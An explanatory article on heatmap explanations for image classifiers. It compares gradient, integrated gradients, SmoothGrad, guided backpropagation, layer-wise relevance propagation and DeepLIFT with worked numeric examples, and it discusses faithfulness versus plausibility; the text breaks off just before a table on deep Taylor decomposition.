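# Heatmap explanations of image classifiers: faithful pixel attribution and the use of human judgement to check it

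## What a pixel heatmap claims about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gazelle" for a photograph or "3" for a handwritten digit. A pixel heatmap is a second image, made afterwards, that is supposed to show how much each pixel of the first mattered to the classifier's output. Researchers make heatmaps because the best classifiers are neural networks, which output a label without giving reasons. A network's workings can be inspected, but they consist of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a particular image got its label.

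### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Much of the research on heatmaps uses MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits (60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it). Each MNIST image shows a white digit on a black background, stored as a 28 by 28 grid of 784 grey values. The classes are the ten digits from 0 to 9.

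A neural network processes these numbers in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Without the nonlinear step, the network would amount to one weighted sum, and each pixel's contribution to the output would be fairly easy to state.

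The last layer produces one number for each class, the class score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The scores are usually then converted into probabilities by softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Each probability depends on the scores of all the classes. If the second score falls from 1 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 79 per cent, although its score is still 2. Heatmaps therefore usually explain the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, takes the score before softmax as the quantity to explain.

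Two network designs dominate image classification. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so the same weights respond to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others, an operation called attention.

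### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel attribution gives each pixel in an image a number meant to express that pixel's contribution to the score for one class. Drawing each number at its pixel's position produces a heatmap. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines heatmaps this way and stresses that each one concerns a single image. Wheels and a handlebar may distinguish bicycles on average, but if a classifier correctly labels a photograph in which they are hidden, it must be relying on something else, perhaps the cyclist.

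"How much a pixel mattered" has at least two meanings, and a classifier with three pixels is enough to separate them. Call the pixel values a, b and c, and let the class score be

f = 2a − b + 3c.

For the image (1, 1, 0), two white pixels and a black one, the score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

A pixel's sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel is brightened slightly. Brightening a raises the score by twice the change in brightness, brightening b lowers it by the same amount as the change, and brightening c raises it by three times the change. The sensitivities are therefore (2, −1, 3), which are the partial derivatives of the score. A pixel's contribution is the amount it added to this image's score compared with an all-black image, which scores 0. Pixel a added 2, pixel b took away 1, and pixel c added nothing because it is already black. The contributions are therefore (2,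 −1, 0), and they sum to the image's score of 1.

So pixel c has the largest sensitivity but no contribution. Both lists are correct, but they measure different quantities in different units. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. An investor puts $100,000 into an investment that grows by a factor of 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 into one that grows by a factor of 10. The investor ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The growth factors show that the next dollar should go into the second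 investment, but the contributions show that most of the $115,000 came from the first.

Samek and colleagues think contributions are the right quantity for explaining a decision. They argue that a derivative indicates what change would make an image more or less like a car, not what in the image is evidence for a car. Contributions do seem right for the question "why this label?", but they require someone to choose a baseline, a reference image that stands for "nothing there". Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, including an image of zeros, the average image, a training example and a blurred copy of the input.

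This choice affects which pixels a map can highlight. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses maps that multiply each pixel's value by a gradient-based number. If zero encodes black, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however well the classifier recognises the ball. It would also miss the open left side of a handwritten 3, which is much of what distinguishes it from an 8, because the pixels there are black and contribute nothing relative to black.

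Most heatmap methods for real networks are meant to show one of these two quantities, whether they compute gradients, pass relevance backwards through the layers or hide parts of the image. Readers need to know which quantity a map shows to interpret it correctly.

### Drawing the map

Turning the numbers into colours involves further choices. Attributions usually carry signs, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses both standard ways of drawing them. One takes absolute values and shows only size. The other keeps the signs and gives positive and negative numbers different colours, commonly red and blue. With contributions (2, −1, 0) for pixels a, b and c, the first way shows a bright, b half as bright and c dark, so b looks like weaker support for the class. The second way shows b in blue, as evidence against the class.

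The sign of a pixel's value can be the most informative part of a heatmap. Samek and colleagues took an image of a 3 and computed a heatmap for the class "9". Blue appeared at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, and red at the lower left, where neither a 9 nor the 3 has a stroke. A map of absolute values would hide the fact that the two regions have opposite signs. *A matter of attitude* (2023) describes a slightly different loss for sensitivities, where taking absolute values makes pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter indistinguishable from pixels that would raise it if they were darker.

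Smilkov and colleagues, however, found that absolute values of the gradient gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although the signs were informative on MNIST, where the digit is always white. They suggest that in photographs the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients with opposite signs.

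The colour scale also affects how a map looks. A few pixels often have far larger values than the rest, and if the largest value sets the top of the scale, nearly the whole map can come out black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this. Scaling each map to its own maximum causes another problem, because the strongest pixel gets the same shade in every map and a map of tiny attributions looks as strong as a map of large ones. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) illustrates this problem and remedies it with a single scale for the whole set of images.

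These heatmaps are often called "saliency maps", which can be confusing. In the study of human vision, saliency refers to what draws the eye, and researchers measure it by recording where people look. A bright cloud in a photograph of a fort may draw every viewer's eye without affecting the classifier's score for "fort".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the classifier's output depends on for that image, or on its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, where a heatmap colours words instead of pixels, and complained that many papers confused the two. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and such a claim can be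 persuasive even when it is false. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the real basis for the prediction. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

A heatmap can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. Samek and colleagues print several heatmaps of one handwritten 3 that illustrate the last two cases. One map highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the missing stroke on the left. A person would point to the same places, so the map is plausible, and it is also faithful if the classifier depends on them. Another map is random noise, which is implausible. It was made without any information about the classifier, so it could match what the classifier uses only by luck.

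A heatmap can also be plausible but unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of heatmaps for a breast MRI classifier, describes how this could happen in medical imaging generally. A heatmap might highlight a lesion, where a radiologist would want the classifier's evidence to be, but a test might show that altering the highlighted region barely changes the prediction.

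A faithful heatmap can look wrong to a viewer. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the pasture around them, because nearly every cow in its training photographs stood on grass. A faithful heatmap for "cow" would colour the grass and leave the animal blank. Many viewers would blame the heatmap, though the fault is in the classifier. Poolpol and colleagues' own classifier got only 57 per cent of its test cases right. They argue that this doesn't excuse an unfaithful map, because a faithful map has to match the model as trained, however badly that model does the task.

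Both properties come in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that anyone who looks for inputs where a method fails will find some. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

### The missing answer key

A classifier's accuracy is easy to check because every MNIST test image is labelled with its correct digit. Heatmaps can't be checked this way, because the labels don't show which pixels led a particular network to score an image as a 3, and ordinary training doesn't specify which pixels the network should use.

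Even if we know which features determine the label, we cannot infer that an accurate network uses them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built artificial images in which objects in the centre and objects near the edge were both supposed to matter, and trained a network that reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. They tested the network and found that it used the objects at the edge and ignored the ones in the centre. A heatmap that coloured the central objects would have matched the intended design of the images but been wrong about the network. Zhang and colleagues connect the result to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information. To know which features a network uses, they set its weights by hand, but this does not give the answer for networks trained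 in the usual way.

Even full knowledge of a classifier's weights doesn't determine a uniquely right heatmap. Suppose the score is ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of two pixels, 0 for black and 1 for white. When both pixels are white, the score is 1, and blackening either one lowers it to 0. Measured by that drop, each pixel contributes 1, so the contributions add up to 2, twice the score. Giving each pixel a half corrects the total, but a half is not how much the score drops when that pixel is blackened. Ancona and colleagues make the general point that one number per pixel is too little to express how pixels act together. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because each method's result depends on its own assumptions. To show how much methods disagree in practice, they cite a comparison of six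 methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A map of the two-pixel classifier that gave most of the credit to a third pixel, absent from the formula, would still be wrong by either way of counting. But "faithful" needs a more precise definition before anyone can measure it, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One published measure deletes the features that an explanation marks as important and rewards a large fall in the score. Another keeps only those features and rewards a small fall. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

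There is no answer key for checking a heatmap, so people may judge it by eye. Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem with gradient maps, which tend to be full of scattered specks. The specks might be an artefact of the method, or the network might depend on those pixels, and it is impossible to tell which from the map alone. Ancona and colleagues warn that people judging by eye favour maps that match their expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong wouldn't need the explanation.

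That argument is strong when people grade maps by how right they look, but weaker against simpler visual checks. A person can see that the maps for "3" and "9" are identical, or that a map stayed the same after someone scrambled the network's weights, without knowing which pixels the network uses.

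## Heatmaps from gradients

The sensitivities of a linear classifier are fixed, but those of a neural network change from one image to the next. The gradient of the class score is the full list of these sensitivities for one image and one class. Drawing the gradient is the simplest way to make a heatmap. These maps have two well-known faults, noise and saturation, and most later methods try to fix one or the other.

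### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed gradient maps for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A network's class score S is not linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

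The method runs an image forward through a trained network and then runs backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training. A signal of 1 starts at the score of the chosen class and travels back towards the pixels, multiplied by the weight of each connection it crosses. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive. Otherwise it stops, because a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. One backward pass gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel.

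A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.5. Other researchers, including Katakam (2026) in *AGOP as Explanation*, add up the absolute values, which gives the same pixel 1.2. The choice of rule can change how pixels rank. A pixel with derivatives 0.6, 0 and 0 gets 0.6 under both rules, which puts it ahead of the first pixel when the largest value is kept and well behind it when the values are added.

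A pixel has a large value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they entered the maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. A segmentation program took the top 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background, then used their colours to outline the object. The method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had been trained on object locations. The maps clearly contain some information about where objects are, even though the network was trained without locations. This is not quite evidence that the maps are faithful, since a network may also use an object's surroundings.

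### Noise and saturation

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradient maps are speckled because the derivatives fluctuate. They took one image, added a faint random pattern in small steps, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the series correctly, but the derivatives changed greatly.

Each ReLU in a network is either on or off for a given image. The gradient stays constant until one of them switches, and then it jumps. A large network has so many ReLUs that an invisible change to the image can switch some of them and so change the gradient.

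*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows how this problem worsens with depth. It proves that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers the correlation is about 0.001, so the two gradients are almost unrelated. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with a standard rescaling step. Later papers, including *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), on weather forecasting, often cite this result to explain noisy maps. But the proof covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the problem to shrink during training. The single-pixel experiment is more direct evidence about trained classifiers, though it is only one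 example.

If this explanation is right, a speckled map can show the gradient accurately and still be a poor guide to the classifier, because a change to the image too small to see would produce a different map.

Saturation is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the gradient were smooth. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

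f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises steadily to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, because 1 − x is negative beyond that point and the ReLU outputs zero. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient is correct, since a small change to x there has no effect. But a gradient map would leave x blank, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

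Something similar can happen when an image classifier already has high confidence in its answer. If a stroke is bright enough to determine the classification, making it slightly brighter or darker may not change the score, in which case the gradient there will be close to zero. A gradient map therefore shows which changes would alter the score, and it can miss the parts of the image that produced it.

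### Gradient times input

One simple response is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the linear classifier f = 2a − b + 3c and the image (1, 1, 0), the products (2, −1, 0) are exactly the pixels' contributions to the output.

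For a network, the estimate assumes that the slope at the image stays the same as a pixel is lowered to zero. In the saturation example this gives 2 × 0 = 0, although setting x to zero would lower the output by 1. The products may also not add up to the score. For ReLU(a + b − 1) with both pixels white, each derivative is 1 and each product is 1, so the products add up to 2, but the score is 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. In the example sequence they print, gradient times input misses GATA, even though the label depended on both patterns.

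The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product of image and gradient even when the gradient has none, which makes the map more plausible but no more faithful.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at the gradient along a whole path of images. The method needs the image x and a baseline x′, usually a black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to x, which for a black baseline is a series of copies of the image that get steadily brighter. The attribution for pixel i is

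IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output to be explained and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In words, it is the change in the pixel's value multiplied by the average derivative along the path.

In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2, so the input at each point is 2α. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The attribution is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

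The method also divides the credit in ReLU(a + b − 1) between the two pixels. As both brighten together from black to white, the ReLU outputs 0 until they reach half brightness. Each derivative is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so each pixel gets 1/2 and the total matches the score. In general, the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

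A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the path. With five points in the saturation example, x takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the actual difference in output. They recommend checking this and adding points if the total is too far off. With one point, the sum uses only the gradient at the image itself, so a black baseline gives the same result as gradient times input.

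Sundararajan and colleagues first applied integrated gradients to several networks, including one that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map gave positive values to the edges of lesions and negative values to their interiors, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Saying only that the network used the lesion would have missed this. But the conclusion relies on the map, whose values depend on the choice of a black baseline.

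Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total. A map can satisfy it and still credit the wrong pixels or look as speckled as a plain gradient map.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' own method goes after the specks. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n,

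where M(x) is the gradient map for image x and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with other methods, including integrated gradients.

If the derivatives fluctuate a lot around an image, their local average should better summarize how the network responds to changes large enough to see. But the average of many gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad approximates the plain gradient of a different classifier, a smoothed model whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of it. This does not hold for a version that averages absolute values.

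The evidence that SmoothGrad produces better maps is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They admit that the improvement may have causes other than smoother derivatives, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the earlier saturation example, with x = 2, a range of 0 to 2 and noise at 20 per cent of that range, the noise pushes x below 1, where the gradient is nonzero, in only about 0.6 per cent of copies. The average gradient is therefore about 0.006, still close to 0.

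The noise can also push pixels outside the range of real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add further noise to the map, and reports that they made up as much as 12.6 per cent of samples in its experiment. MNIST seems especially prone to this problem because most of its pixels are black. Unless the values are clipped, noise will push a black pixel below the minimum value in about half of the copies.

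### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods get cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolution method to show which pattern in an image activated a particular neuron. The method sets every other neuron in that layer to zero, then reverses each step of the forward pass until it reaches the pixels. Many convolutional networks include max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. The method records where each of these values came from and sends the signal back to that place. It then applies a ReLU to the signal and filters it with the transposed weights.

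Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation stops the backward signal where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, while deconvolution stops it where the signal itself is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. The table applies the three rules to four ReLUs, where y is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and R is the signal coming back from the layer above.

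| y | R | Plain gradient: passes R if y > 0 | Deconvolution: passes R if R > 0 | Guided backpropagation: passes R if both are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the last two columns are not true gradients. They wanted to block signals from neurons that lower the activation they were trying to picture. This removes a lot of clutter, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that the pictures are also clean because both methods partly redraw the input image.

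The reason lies in the first layer, where each neuron compares a small patch of the image with a pattern of weights called a filter. When a signal passes back through the neuron, it adds a copy of the filter to the heatmap at the patch's position. Guided backpropagation adds only filters that fired on that patch, and always with a positive sign. A filter fires when the patch resembles it, so the sum of many such filters looks like the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that this resemblance appears even with random weights, provided there are enough filters. In a trained network, many first-layer filters detect edges, so plain areas disappear and the result resembles a line drawing. Deconvolution adds filters whether or not they fired, and produces a similar picture only when max-pooling selects among them.

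If a method only redraws the input image, its maps should look much the same whichever class the user asks about. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by computing maps for two randomly chosen classes and measuring the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. The plain gradient map, though noisy, is therefore the best of the three for explaining a particular label.

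Blocking negative signals also discards real evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation can identify negative influences on the output. Both methods can also miss positive influences. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, the output rises with x and the plain gradient is 1. But x raises the output by reducing the activation of a neuron that lowers it, so the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1. Both methods block this signal and give x a value of 0.

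### Use in recent research

These methods date from 2013 to 2017, and several are still standard baselines. Katakam tested a new method against the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, among others. Four of the tasks used 8 by 8 images containing a four-pixel shape that determined the class. A fifth used rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. The scores below measure how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the shape or the objects, where 1 is a perfect match. The table leaves out one of the small-image tasks because no method scored above 0.01 on it. In that task, the class depended only on how the shape's pixel values combined.

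| Method | Shape added to background | Shape multiplied into background | Shape moved and rotated | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |

Of these methods, integrated gradients did best on two of the four tasks shown and worse than a random map on the other two, where SmoothGrad came first. Katakam attributes the failure to multiplying the shapes onto the random background, which scales the gradients at the shape's pixels and makes them unreliable along the whole path. The scores should be treated with some caution as a measure of faithfulness, because a network may not use every pixel of a shape, let alone every object in a scene.

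Other recent work relies on the same few methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the two standard attributions of their kind. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with about 50 copies to reduce the noise in its own maps, but concedes that this noise might reflect real features of the model. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation now seem to get less attention. Katakam's comparison includes neither, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions guided backpropagation in its history of earlier methods.

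## Heatmaps from relevance passed back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the whole class score among the neurons in the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They hoped it would explain the decision itself, and thought a gradient, which describes how the score would change if the image changed, could not do this.

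### Sharing out the score

The amount that a neuron or pixel holds at any stage is its relevance, R. Suppose neuron i has activation xᵢ and feeds neuron j in the next layer through the weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and j's total input is zⱼ, the sum of all such contributions plus j's bias. The basic rule gives neuron i the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of j's relevance. Neuron i collects a share from every neuron it feeds:

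Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

A neuron that supplied 30 per cent of j's input therefore gets 30 per cent of j's relevance, and one whose contribution had the opposite sign to the total input gets a share with the opposite sign to j's relevance. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. A ReLU that outputs zero contributed nothing to the layer above, so it has no relevance to pass on.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint, and the basic rule is only one way to meet it. The relevance in every layer has to add up to the class score f(x):

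f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ,

where j and i run over two neighbouring layers and p runs over the pixels. This is conservation, which amounts to completeness at every layer.

When a network has biases, the relevance of the pixels may not add up to the score. In ReLU(a + b − 1), the two white pixels get 2 in total, as with gradient times input, although the score is 1. The missing −1 belongs to the bias, and the method can leave it there or spread it over the pixels.

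### A network with two hidden neurons

A small network without biases shows the procedure in full. Both pixels, a and b, have the value 1:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b) = 1
h₂ = ReLU(a + b) = 2
f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5.

Neuron h₁ contributed 1 to the score of 5 and h₂ contributed 4, so those are their relevances. Neuron h₁ received 2 from pixel a and −1 from pixel b, and it passes those amounts back. Neuron h₂ received equal contributions from the two pixels, so it passes back 2 of its 4 to each. The relevance of pixel a is therefore 2 + 2 = 4, and that of pixel b is −1 + 2 = 1.

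Now suppose neurons pass relevance only to inputs that contributed positively. Neuron h₁ gives its whole relevance of 1 to a, and h₂ splits its 4 as before. In total, a receives 3 and b receives 2.

Both answers add up to 5 and conserve relevance in the hidden layer, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Bach and colleagues knew this and gave a cruder example, a rule that splits the score in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. For the linear classifier f = 2a − b + 3c and the image (1, 1, 0), that rule would give a two thirds of the score and b one third. These shares add up to the score, but the map would show b as support for the class even though b lowers the score.

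### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero. A neuron that receives 1.01 from one input and −1 from another has a total of 0.01, so it passes back 101 times its relevance to the first and −100 times to the second. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

The drawback is that some relevance is lost at every step. With ε = 1 in the two-neuron network, a gets about 1.9 and b about 0.7, so nearly half of the score is lost. The loss is also uneven, because h₁ has a smaller total input than h₂. The negative share that h₁ passes to b shrinks by 58 per cent, while the positive shares from h₂ shrink by 44 per cent.

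On photographs, Bach and colleagues found that ε = 0.01 gave finely detailed maps with a lot of negative relevance, while ε = 100 gave coarser maps with less of it. They suggest this happens because a neuron whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel produces large negative shares of relevance, and ε dampens such a neuron most because its total is small. They checked this on only a few images and don't claim it holds in general.

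Their other rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α + β = 1.

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, zⱼ⁺ is the sum of these, and a superscript minus marks the same quantities for negative contributions. The parameters α and β control how much blue appears in a red and blue map. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1, so a neuron with one unit of relevance passes back 2 units to its positive inputs and −1 to its negative ones. Their maps with this setting are mostly positive.

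Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which removes all blue from the map. In a deep network, the map may then hardly depend on which class the user asked about. The formula is also undefined for neurons with no negative inputs, such as h₂, whose second fraction is 0/0. A program that treats this fraction as zero with α = 2 would pass back 8 units instead of 4.

### When the rule reduces to gradient times input

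In the two-neuron network, the derivative of the score is 2 + 2 = 4 for a and −1 + 2 = 1 for b. Both pixels have the value 1, so gradient times input is (4, 1), which is the same result as the basic rule gives.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule, with ε small enough to ignore, equals gradient times input if every nonlinear function in the network is a ReLU. They show that LRP amounts to backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different proof.

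The results can differ greatly with other functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01. The ratio of output to input is then about 50, although the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, such large ratios concentrated the relevance on a few pixels, and the maps were useless.

For the many classifiers that use ReLUs, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so it has the same faults. In the saturation example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero, so it receives no relevance and passes none to x. The alpha-beta rule and a large ε give different results from gradient times input, but conservation doesn't require either.

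### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, deal with saturation by comparing the network's activations on an image with its activations on a baseline, which they call the reference input. For MNIST, they use an all-black image as the reference. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both inputs and passes back the difference between each neuron's two activations.

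At a nonlinear function g, DeepLIFT uses the change in output divided by the change in input,

m = (g(z) − g(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰),

where z⁰ is the input during the reference run. These multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so m is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and x gets 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole rise in the output.

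DeepLIFT also avoids the sudden jumps in attribution that gradient times input can produce. For ReLU(x − 10), as x passes 10, gradient times input changes the attribution to x from 0 to just over 10, balanced by −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 attributes to x only the small increase in the output.

This version is called the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues prove that it matches the epsilon rule if the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases and every nonlinear function outputs zero for an input of zero. If the functions are also ReLUs, all these methods reduce to gradient times input, so DeepLIFT also gives (4, 1) in the two-neuron network. They found that Rescale approximates integrated gradients well and is much faster to compute. The approximation was poor in networks that multiply one neuron's output by another's, where DeepLIFT's contributions may not sum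 to the difference between the output and its reference value.

Rescale can still give no relevance to an input that matters. Suppose the score is the smaller of two pixel values, p = 3 and q = 2, computed as p − ReLU(p − q). Rescale assigns the whole score of 2 to q and none to p, as integrated gradients would, even though lowering p to zero would reduce the score to zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, measures the effects of the ReLU's positive and negative inputs separately. On its own, the positive input of 3 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. With the negative input of −2 already present, it raises the output only from 0 to 1, so its average effect is 2. By the same reasoning, the average effect of the negative input is −1. Subtracting these effects from what each pixel adds directly leaves p with 3 − 2 = 1 and q with 0 − (−1) = 1. Of the backpropagation methods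 they compared, RevealCancel was also the best at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one MNIST digit into another.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether there was any analytical reason to share relevance in proportion to contributions. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives such a reason. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and looks for a root point, a nearby set of inputs for which that function is zero. It then uses a straight-line approximation to credit each input with the function's slope with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's distance from its value at the root point.

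Different root points lead to different rules. The table shows this for h₁ = ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1), where the slopes are 2 and −1 and the relevance to distribute is 1.

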